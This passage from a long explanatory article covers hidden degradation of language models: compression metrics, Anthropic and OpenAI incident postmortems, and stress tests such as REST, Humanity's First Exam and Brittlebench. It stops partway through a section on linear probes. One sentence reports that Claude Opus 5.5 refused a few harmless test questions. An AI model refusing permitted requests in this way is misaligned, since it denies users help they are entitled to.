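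KL divergence is harder to interpret. If a small disturbance doubles, the gaps between tokens' scores shift about twice as far, but KL divergence roughly quadruples. The flip rate therefore grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence, and the multiplier varied about fourfold between models and texts. On GSM8K solutions, for example, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, which raises the average without causing many flips. Felicio compared copies from different models and texts whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. The copy with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 11% of cases and the lower total variation in 1%. The rule for total variation is only approximate, and for one new model on computer code the typical ratio fell to 0.91.

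Neither KL divergence nor flip rate shows whether the changes in a compressed model are for the worse. At the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate on GSM8K, one pruning method lowered Gemma-3-4B's accuracy by 33.3 points, and another raised it by 4.8.

Very small divergences seem harmless on ordinary benchmarks. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that as the noise added to models increased, accuracy held steady as long as KL divergence stayed below 0.01. Beyond that, accuracy fell sooner in mathematics and coding than in finding a fact in a long text.

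### Hidden damage or an unrelated benchmark

A sceptic could object that the AIME24 results do not involve hidden damage. MMLU mostly tests knowledge and AIME24 tests mathematics, so pruning may have removed layers needed only for mathematics. That would be the loss of a separate ability, not hidden damage to the ability MMLU measures. AIME24 problems are also much harder than most MMLU questions, so the comparison is not between an easy task and the same task under load.

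Shrestha and colleagues provide good evidence for part of this objection. They gave pruned models simple sums with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing a quarter of the layers cut average accuracy from 72.5% to 29%, and fine-tuning brought it back only to 51.1%. The models had lost basic arithmetic, so length alone did not explain their trouble with longer problems. In one written solution, a pruned model multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. A short arithmetic test would find this fault without the need for a sophisticated stress test.

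However, the model's MMLU answers can also show signs of damage. When Dutta and colleagues removed the last layers of Llama-2-13B one by one, its MMLU accuracy held steady, but the number of answers that flipped between right and wrong rose almost linearly. The missing layers must have affected how the model handled these questions, even though the gains and losses cancelled out.

How researchers score MMLU also matters. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. When they scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, only removing the earliest layers made much difference. When the models had to write an answer to the same questions, removing middle or deep layers caused substantial losses. Requiring written answers is closer to a suprathreshold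 test because it increases the demands without changing the questions. These losses are in tension with Gromov and colleagues' finding that written reasoning on MMLU survived pruning, though they used a much larger model and usually repaired it by fine-tuning.

Quantization alters weights throughout the model, so the benchmark score cannot have held up simply because the damage was somewhere else. More likely, the original model had enough margin on most questions to absorb the error. Kujawa and Liberman's mice similarly kept normal thresholds because a slightly louder tone made up for the missing fibres.

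*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) tested this idea with 16 short-answer tasks and eight models. The models were damaged by adding random noise, setting weights to zero, disabling neurons (the units within a layer), deleting random layers, and applying three standard compression methods. Within each model, abilities failed in nearly the same order under every method, which suggests that the location of the damage does not decide which abilities fail. The typical correlation in that order was 0.90 between different kinds of random damage and 0.875 between random damage and compression. Tasks on which the original model had small margins failed first. Within a task, facts with rare answers failed first, such as the names of less frequently mentioned capital cities.

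Wang and Bagci describe the decline with a simple formula:

share of score kept = exp(−n · h)

Here h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task, with scores measured above the level of guessing. Under random damage, n was typically 1.5 times as large as for multiple choice when the model had to write the answer, 2.5 times as large when it had to give the answer in JSON, a structured data format, and 8 times as large when it had to write the answer twice in a set template. Damage that left 95% of the multiple-choice score would therefore leave about 93%, 88% and 66% of the scores on these tasks, respectively. But most of the failures in the hardest format came from not following the template, and most of those responses still contained the right answer. A demanding format can therefore reveal damage that multiple choice misses, but a lower score in that format doesn't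 show that the model has lost the knowledge.

These results apply to short answers. Across four longer tasks and four models, only 10 of the 16 combinations kept their expected place in the order, and multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning. One possible reason is that small errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete a 200-step solution without error 82% of the time. If pruning lowers its accuracy per step to 99%, that falls to 13%, even though the model would still score about 99% on a test of single steps. This calculation assumes that any error ruins the solution, but models can catch some of their mistakes. Pruning may also weaken this ability, since Wang and colleagues found that s1.1-7B checked its work less than half as often after losing a layer.

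## Deployed systems that got worse while evaluations looked normal

Companies that run language models for millions of people have also degraded them, mostly by accident. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which published accounts of two episodes, in September 2025 and April 2026.

Ears deteriorate with age, but running a model doesn't change its weights, so if a deployed model gets worse, there must be another cause. Someone may have changed the weights, the precision of the arithmetic, the software or hardware that runs the model, its settings or its prompts. The context (all the text the model reads before it answers) may also have changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several changes that companies make to deployed models, including fine-tuning, quantization and new system prompts (standing instructions that the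 model receives before the user's request). Ordinary server monitoring won't reveal the damage because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, it counts errors, and a server that returns a poor answer has not produced an error.

The context matters most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps and often keep notes between sessions. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, describe the memory of such a system like this:

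M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t); θ)

An AI system's memory is updated with each session's conversation, so it changes even if the settings, including the choice of model that writes the notes, stay the same. Researchers planted facts in simulated conversations lasting 50 to 200 sessions, then asked about them at intervals, using six models and ten memory systems. Accuracy generally fell over time. Some facts disappeared when the system summarised its notes, and similar entries crowded out others. The replies could still be well-formed when the memory no longer held the answer.

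### Three faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), describes three faults that overlapped in the software and hardware that run Claude.

| Fault | Models affected | Dates | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer contexts | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; repairs began on 4 September | Worse answers |
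| Wrong configuration on some Google-designed chips | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code |
| Compiler error in the step that picks the next token | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Late August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | The most likely token sometimes disappeared |

The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The fault affected some users more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. Among customers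 who reached Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud service, the fault never affected more than 0.18% of requests.

The compiler error is a good example of damage that leaves the weights intact. The model calculated its probabilities in 16-bit arithmetic, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most likely. A shortcut for finding the top candidates had a deeper fault and sometimes returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and the software loses the first, the output has to come from the two very unlikely tokens. A workaround had hidden this problem from December 2024 until August, when engineers removed it believing they had fixed the cause.

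Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes Anthropic's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that marks only the final answer gives full credit to a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it, but a programmer watching the model work can see the mistake.

Averaging would also have hidden much of the damage. Suppose misrouting lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on the requests it affected. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 points, and by only 3.2 points even in the worst hour. An evaluation could detect these drops only if its test questions went through the faulty route. One of Anthropic's remedies was to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public, which suggests some of its earlier tests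 had not covered those systems properly.

The episode is therefore only partly a failure of benchmarks. In a comment quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Mike Hearn was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of software at a time. A unit test could check that the token-picking step never loses the most likely token, without using any benchmark questions.

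### Complaints about Codex in October 2025

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool, and found no single large fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the team's use of Codex nor its main product statistics had shown an immediate problem. Engineers then ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found that some older machines performed slightly worse. They also found a fault in how the software restricted the choice of tokens, which could make the model switch languages mid-sentence. This fault affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

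Some of the decline came from how people used Codex. When a conversation nearly fills the context, the model summarises it and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. More sessions were using compaction, and in evaluations, performance fell with each round of it. Two users with the same model and software could therefore get results of different quality because one kept a conversation going longer. Zhu and colleagues found the same kind of loss in their simulated agents.

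Users had also complained that Codex was taking longer to finish tasks. OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved overall, but in a few of the reported sessions, the model kept retrying a task and allowing more time on each attempt, so those users had good reason to complain.

### Three product changes in spring 2026

Anthropic's second episode involved Claude Code and two related products. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that Anthropic had changed three things in the harness, the software that supplies the model with instructions, history and tools.

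On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes took so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April, after users said they would rather have better answers. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort, so the company knew about the trade-off but underestimated it. Anthropic also announced the change inside the program, but not everyone noticed.

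Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that it can refer back to why it made each edit. On 26 March, to save time and money, Anthropic introduced a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a programming error, the software deleted it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

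The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software tests, and trials by Anthropic's staff. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which a benchmark of separate questions would never include. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed the fault on 10 April.

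On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

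This is probably the closest of these cases to a normal audiogram with poor hearing in noise, since the original tests showed no loss but a wider set did. But a drop that small can be hard to distinguish from chance. By Miller's formula, a fall from 80% to 77% would need about 1,400 tasks to be statistically significant, if researchers treat the two scores as separate tests. Anthropic does not say how many tasks its evaluation contained. Both models showed the drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

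The changes did not alter the models' weights or affect the API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude directly. Someone who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in early April would have found nothing wrong with it, while Claude Code was running the same model at lower effort and sometimes deleting its reasoning. Willison (2026) likewise attributes the problems to the harness and not the models. A test of the model alone could not have measured the decline in the whole system's processing.

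### Users' complaints as evidence

Users noticed these problems before the companies understood them, much as patients with hidden hearing loss notice their difficulty before any test detects it. In August 2025, developers shared poor answers from Claude online, and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic identified the faults only after numerous complaints. In both episodes, Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

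PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* describes a complaint by Laurenzo, an AMD executive whose team had searched months of logs and dated the decline to February. In early April 2026, a member of the Claude Code team who posts on Hacker News as bcherny replied that a display change had hidden the model's reasoning from the logs, which could make the model seem to be thinking less. When another user said the problem persisted at high effort, he asked for examples to find out whether there was a fault or the results were "within variance". A fault that deleted the model's earlier reasoning was still active at the time, though nobody has shown that it caused that user's trouble.

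Anthropic's later account supported the general complaint but not all its details. The earliest change it lists dates from March, so the account does not explain a decline in February. In his reply, bcherny mentioned another possible reason: Opus 4.6 had arrived on 9 February with a new default that let the model decide how long to think. A commenter who claimed to have written the AMD report thought Anthropic was deliberately cutting back reasoning when its servers were busy. Anthropic denies reducing quality to cope with demand.

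Estimates of the damage also varied. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in code quality, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. That figure cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 3%, which came from one evaluation of one change. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode, which found security flaws in 52% of tasks with Opus 4.7 and 51% with the older Opus 4.1. These rates are nearly the same and come from two different models, so they are poor evidence of a sudden decline.

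Complaints are also so common that a burst of them proves little. The AI Downside's *'Gotten Lazy'* (2026) collected one week of Reddit complaints from late August 2026. Users said that Perplexity's answers had become lazy, DeepSeek was weaker through some providers and Claude had become terse. The article identified no technical cause. Some of these users may have been right, but people also complain about price rises, lower usage limits and the loss of a model they liked.

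Complaints are much more useful when engineers can trace them. OpenAI added a feedback command to Codex that linked each report to the conversation and the exact hardware that served it, and the team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. Anthropic had more difficulty tracing complaints in 2025 because its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Doctors have no equivalent of the Codex command, since they cannot replay a conversation that a patient failed to follow.

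### Investigations by the companies themselves

Nearly all the evidence about these incidents comes from the companies responsible. They chose what to examine and publish, and outsiders could not check the test scores that had looked normal. The companies also have commercial reasons to describe a fault as brief and accidental. Anthropic published embarrassing details, which makes its accounts more believable, but outsiders cannot verify its statement that it never reduces quality because of demand. We also cannot tell from these cases how often hidden degradation happens, because companies are unlikely to investigate a decline that nobody notices.

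Even a sincere investigation can miss a fault, as OpenAI's investigation of Codex did. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside developer, traces the fault to a version released on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. A security change had altered the environment variables, the settings that one program passes to another, for programs that Codex started. Fitch says the system then fell back quietly, without an obvious error message. Fitch reported the cause in January 2026, and OpenAI then fixed the fault.

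Public notices from late 2026 contain less information about answer quality. On 27 October, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation affecting three parts of its API, and the first notice gave no cause. A month later, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reported a rise in errors on requests to the model. "Degraded performance" on a status page can therefore mean failed requests, which ordinary monitoring detects easily, rather than worse answers.

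Outsiders can at least detect that a service has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a project that sent hourly requests to 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for a single output token. The researchers found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. Of those changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. A shift in probabilities does not show that a model got worse, and two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details. Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly.

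## Stress tests that use only the model's answers

Outsiders have to give a commercial model tasks and grade its answers to find out whether it has got worse, and not merely changed. Saturated benchmarks are too easy to show much, so some researchers have built stress tests, which take tasks that models can already do and add load, variation or repetition. Anyone who can send a model questions can run these tests without access to its weights or activations.

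### Several problems in one prompt

Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, made old benchmarks harder by putting several questions into the same prompt. They call the number of questions the stress level, s. At a stress level of 3, one prompt contains questions 1, 2 and 3, the next contains questions 2, 3 and 4, and so on, returning to question 1 when the benchmark runs out. Every question therefore appears once in each position, so none has the advantage of always coming first. The prompt tells the model to answer the questions one by one, and the score is the average share of correct answers:

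Accuracy(s) = (1/N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ / s)

N is the number of questions in the benchmark, which is also the number of prompts, and cᵢ is the number of questions in prompt i that the model answers correctly. A model that answers two of three questions correctly earns two thirds of the credit for that prompt.

The researchers tested 34 models on seven benchmarks. On MATH-500 they used stress levels of 3, 5, 7 and 9 and averaged the four results.

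| Model | One question at a time | Several at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 93.0% | 66.75% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.6% | 88.97% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 93.8% | 83.30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.2% | 69.92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0% | 92.09% |

The top two models in the table are smaller ones trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. When the questions are asked one at a time, the two models' scores differ by 1.6 points, about one standard error by Miller's formula. Under load the gap is 22 points, or nearly nine standard errors, even if each of the 500 questions counts only once. All these models date from early 2025 and are far behind current ones, but their scores still show that a benchmark near its ceiling can become informative again without new questions.

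Pan and colleagues attribute much of the decline to overthinking, meaning long and redundant reasoning about problems that don't need it. On AIME24, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used a large share of its reasoning tokens on the first question. DeepSeek-R1 and other models that performed well on the stress test used fewer tokens on the first question. Accuracy was generally lower on later questions, and models did better when the easy problems came first.

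This explanation is probably incomplete, because raising the output limit from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 made almost no difference. A higher limit should have helped if models were only running out of room for the later questions. DeepSeek-R1's most common faults on AIME24 were skipping questions and reasoning incorrectly. For a smaller model, Light-R1-7B, endless repetition and cut-off answers made up almost half of the errors. The repetition resembles the looping in models with missing layers.

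### Sixteen attempts at easy questions

A tester can also keep the conditions the same and check whether the model succeeds every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) does this with 544 simple prompts. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count the mugs in front that have no steam rising. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants that use different names, wording or pictures. About 58% of the prompts include an image.

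The researchers, who work at Google, looked for weak spots by studying social media posts about simple mistakes by leading models, then writing new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to fail. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models got it wrong. The scores therefore do not show how often models fail at everyday tasks. But 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after the questions were finished, so the researchers could not have selected questions based on those models' mistakes.

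To check that the questions were easy, four people answered each of 315 original questions without calculators, web search or AI. They got 80.3% right. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of the four people had solved its original question, then dropped 115 more families for ambiguities or other faults. On the remaining 136 original questions, people were right 90.8% of the time, typically in about a minute.

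Each model answered every prompt six times. From these answers the researchers estimated pass^4, the probability that four attempts at the same prompt all succeed. If c of the six answers were correct, the estimate is the share of all possible sets of four answers that contain no mistake:

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. Six correct answers give 100%, five give 33% and four give 7%. Multiplying the results for the four prompts gives the family score, which is the probability that all 16 attempts succeed. One wrong answer out of 24 cuts a family's score from 100% to 33%.

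The last column below shows what the family score would be if every attempt failed independently with the same probability. It is the single-attempt accuracy raised to the 16th power.

| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts | All 16, if failures were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
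| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and averaged 85.8% when all 16 attempts had to succeed. Their family scores have margins of error of 4 to 6 points either way, so the order of neighbouring models means little. Some failures were also unrelated to ability. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points because it refused to answer a few harmless questions.

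About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging directions. Among the broad categories of question, people, by contrast, were most accurate on the visual ones and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following, where the models did best.

Kelly and colleagues say the family score measures the models' reliability floor on tasks that people find easy. But on a single attempt, the best models were right more often than the people. If people's mistakes were independent, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would get 16 attempts in a row right only 21% of the time. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly, so it isn't clear that the leading models are less consistent than a person on these tasks.

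### When repetition adds information

Much of the top five models' average drop from 97% to 86% occurs because the test requires many successes in a row. Suppose that one model is right 98% of the time and another 96%, and that their failures are independent. The chance of 16 successes in a row is 0.98¹⁶, or 72%, for the first model and 0.96¹⁶, or 52%, for the second, so the gap between them grows from 2 points to 20.

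The larger gap in family scores does not make the models easier to tell apart. With 136 families, the difference between 72% and 52% is about 3.5 standard errors. Those families contain 2,176 attempts, and the difference between 98% and 96% accuracy on individual attempts is about 3.9 standard errors. The family score separates the models slightly less well because it counts a family with one failure the same as a family with five. A tester who wanted only to rank these two models could count the correct answers.

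Repeating prompts adds information when a model's failures cluster on particular prompts. Suppose two models are each right 98% of the time. One has a 2% chance of failing each attempt at any prompt, while the other always fails the same 2% of prompts and never fails the rest. If each prompt is run 16 times, the first model gets all 16 answers right on 72% of prompts and the second on 98%. Retrying a failed prompt will usually correct the first model's error but never the second's.

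Real failures cluster, so all the observed family scores in the table are well above those in the last column. GPT-6.2 Astra is close to the second imaginary model. Its results imply that it failed about 11 of the 544 prompts every time and made very few other mistakes. GPT-6.2 Sol was less consistent, solving slightly more prompts than Astra at least once in four attempts (98.4% against 97.9%) but fewer on all four (95.8% against 97.5%). These differences are within the margins of error, but they illustrate a contrast in consistency that single-attempt accuracy would not show.

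The failures cluster mostly within single prompts. For the top 12 models, the family scores were only 2 to 8 points higher than they would be if failures on the four prompts in a family were unrelated. A model that miscounts the objects in one picture usually counts them correctly in a very similar one. Different models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant, although the researchers had checked that it was unambiguous.

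Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail because they lack the underlying ability. Their evidence is that the top models solved nearly every family at least once in 16 attempts. But a model can pass that test while failing one of the four prompts every time, as GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes did. Whether the model then lacks an ability depends on how narrowly one defines the ability.

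The study also contains a comparison closer to hidden degradation, because the researchers ran the same models at different levels of reasoning effort. Anthropic's engineers had made a similar change to Claude Code in March 2026. These are the results for GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Measure | Highest effort | Low effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one of four attempts correct | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| One attempt | 97.8% | 94.9% |
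| All four attempts correct | 97.5% | 90.7% |
| All 16 attempts in a family correct | 92.4% | 74.3% |

A test that measured only whether the model could solve each prompt within four attempts would have shown no change. Here the family score also separates the two settings better than plain accuracy does, by about 4.3 standard errors compared with 2.3 if the runs are treated as separate tests. This is because the failures were confined to a few prompts at the highest effort but spread over many more at low effort.

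Lower effort affected some tasks more than others. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score on mathematics and rule-following fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on visual questions fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A tester who used only visual questions would hardly have noticed the change.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the consistency of an agent's results from the consistency of its steps and of the time and money it uses. An agent that always finishes a task but sometimes takes ten times as many steps would still get a perfect family score.

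### Rewording the question

People phrase the same question differently and make typing mistakes, and neither should change a model's answer. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from well-known benchmarks without changing the correct answers. They reworded questions, added typing errors, deleted minor words, changed the spacing, and put quotation marks or blank lines around the text. Reviewers judged that 99.8% of the altered questions they checked still contained everything needed to answer them.

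On six multiple-choice benchmarks, rewording lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 0.38 points and GPT-5's by 5.66 points. Typing errors and other damage to individual words lowered their scores by 6.49 and 9.32 points, respectively. These figures are larger than the typical effect because the researchers took the largest drop within each group of changes. Both models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

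Typing errors are perhaps the closest equivalent in text to background noise, because a tester can add more of them until the model fails. Romanou and colleagues did this with two open-weight models, and accuracy fell fairly steadily as errors increased. Quotation marks, blank lines and extra spaces had less regular effects. Rewording may do less harm because GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and its standardised phrasing could make some questions easier.

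Romanou and colleagues also separated two reasons why a model's results vary. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

Var(Y) = V(item) + V(prompt)

V(item) is the variation between questions in how often the model gets them right. V(prompt) is the variation in whether it gets different versions of the same question right. Suppose a model is right on 90% of all versions. If it gets every version of nine questions right and every version of the tenth wrong, V(prompt) is zero. If it gets nine out of ten versions of every question right, V(item) is zero. V(prompt) was more than a quarter of the total for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open-weight models.

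The researchers ran each version only once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from chance. A model that sometimes answers the same question differently will also appear sensitive to wording. They therefore treat V(prompt) as an upper limit on the effect of wording. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) runs the same system on the same task repeatedly to measure how much the results vary when the question stays the same. A convincing test of rewording needs several wordings, each run several times.

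Small studies of rewording are hard to interpret for other reasons. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found that two models with about 7 billion weights lost 6 to 10 points on school science questions when the questions were reworded. But the automatic checks covered only such things as length, and some of the reworded questions added or left out information. In *Magenta* (2026), rewording the 30 problems from a 2026 mathematics competition lowered one large model's accuracy from 90.0% to 86.7%, a loss of one problem, and a small model's from 80.0% to 70.0%, a loss of three.

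Rewording questions may also reveal little that accuracy does not. *FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on differently worded versions of mathematical theorems. On a set where the models were 86% to 96% accurate, the correlation between accuracy and inconsistency across wordings was −0.965, so measuring inconsistency added little information in the range where stress tests are most needed. The relationship did not hold on harder theorems, where accuracy was between 38% and 81%.

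### Changing the numbers

*Magenta* notes that changing the quantities in a problem, and therefore its answer, would be a stronger test than rewording. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) did this with a short puzzle: if Alice has three brothers and two sisters, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is three, because his sisters are Alice and her two sisters. The researchers varied the numbers of brothers and sisters, up to seven of each, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times.

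GPT-4 averaged 48%, but it was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another. The researchers then kept the first part of the puzzle but asked how many girls there are in total. The new question has the same answer and needs the same addition, but the large swings in accuracy mostly disappeared. The models could evidently read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl, so their difficulty was in working out what the original question required.

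Reasoning models from 2025 had trouble similar to GPT-4's with a version about friends instead of siblings. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on it, compared with 97% on MATH-500. Scores for OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less, though the researchers could not rule out that o1-preview had seen similar puzzles in training.

### Old limits and new damage

A poor result under stress may reflect a limit the model always had. Nothing in Pan and colleagues' results suggests that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was ever better at handling several problems at once, so its score of 67% is not evidence of a loss. Similarly, a patient's poor score for speech in noise does not show that the patient used to do better.

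Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself can settle the question, and Pan and colleagues happened to test some related models. Other developers had trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B further to produce AReaL-boba-RL-7B and Light-R1-7B-DS.

| Test | Original | AReaL-boba-RL-7B | Light-R1-7B-DS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500, one question at a time | 93.0% | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| MATH-500, nine at once | 49.4% | 38.1% | 39.1% |
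| AIME24, one question at a time | 54.2% | 61.3% | 55.8% |
| AIME24, average under load | 16.5% | 21.4% | 16.6% |

On MATH-500, the extra training seemed to help slightly or make no difference, but both new versions did much worse than the original when given nine questions at once. This is a good candidate for hidden degradation because the standard score held up while the stress score fell, and the original was available as a reference model. However, AReaL-boba-RL-7B did better than the original on AIME24 even under load, which counts against a general loss. The training may have encouraged longer reasoning, which would help with hard problems but hurt when the model has to answer nine easier ones together.

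### Load as a separate skill

Besides doing the mathematics, a model answering nine questions at once has to keep track of them, divide its effort between them and report every answer. A low score could come from failing at any of these extra tasks, just as a low score on a speech-in-noise test can come from poor attention or memory.

Pan and colleagues' results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rule out the simplest version of this objection. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B could follow the format, since its accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 89.1% with up to 12 of these problems in a prompt. But training that rewards short reasoning had a large effect on harder problems. Efficient-R1-7B, which had such training, scored 88.2% on MATH-500 with one question at a time, below R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's 93.0%. With nine at once, it scored 66.0% and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 49.4%. Efficient-R1-7B was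 probably no better at mathematics but had learned to reason more efficiently.

If all stress tests measured the same underlying soundness, they should roughly agree on which models are fragile. Five models appear in both Pan and colleagues' study and Nezhurina and colleagues' table for the friends puzzle.

| Model | MATH-500, one at a time | MATH-500, several at once | Puzzle about friends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
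| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0% | 92.1% | 58.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.6% | 89.0% | 0.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89.8% | 81.3% | 15.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 93.0% | 66.8% | 10.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 90.4% | 53.9% | 69.8% |

At the extremes, the two tests rank the models in nearly opposite order. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B coped well with several problems at once but almost never solved the puzzle, while s1.1-32B did worst with several problems at once and best on the puzzle. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, and the puzzle is only one kind of problem. Still, a model that passes one stress test can fail another badly, so calling a model "robust" means little unless we specify the kind of stress.

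Control tasks can narrow down the cause. The question about the total number of girls showed that GPT-4's trouble was not with arithmetic. If a model does worse when given several problems at once, a tester could keep the same long prompt but ask the model to answer only one of the questions. If accuracy recovered, the length of the prompt would not be the cause of the drop.

### Training for the test

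Once a stress test is public, developers can train models to pass it, deliberately or by collecting web pages that contain it. Nezhurina and colleagues published the puzzle about Alice in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the next month, solved it almost every time. But the model did badly on a closely related puzzle, about Alice and a brother called Bob, that had not been public before the model's release. The researchers suspect that the original puzzle had leaked into the training data.

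They showed that this could happen by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle. On most versions, the model went from getting almost no answers right to getting nearly all of them right. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, so changing a name was not enough to reveal what it had learned. But it still failed the puzzle with both Alice and Bob.

Kelly and colleagues have kept 432 of their 544 prompts private for this reason. That protects against accidental leaks, but testing a commercial model normally means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Writing new questions for each round would be safer, though they might be harder or easier than the old ones. A lower score would then show that the model had got worse only if the earlier version was still available to answer the same questions.

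## Measuring a model's internal processing directly

Testers who have a model's weights can examine its internal processing as well as its answers. They can record every activation while the model runs on any input, then run the same input again and change one activation partway through the calculation to see what difference it makes. They can also repeat these measurements after someone compresses or retrains the model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that this is almost the reverse of the usual situation in science, because researchers know every connection in the network exactly and can read all its variables at once, but most of the numbers have no obvious meaning.

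Only the developer can make these measurements on most commercial models, so published studies mostly use open-weight models that are smaller and older than the leading ones.

### Probes for true and false statements

The most common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To find out whether activations separate true statements from false ones, they feed the model many statements of both kinds and record the list of activations h at some layer after the last word of each. They then fit a list of weights w and an offset b so that this formula gives values near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones:

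P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

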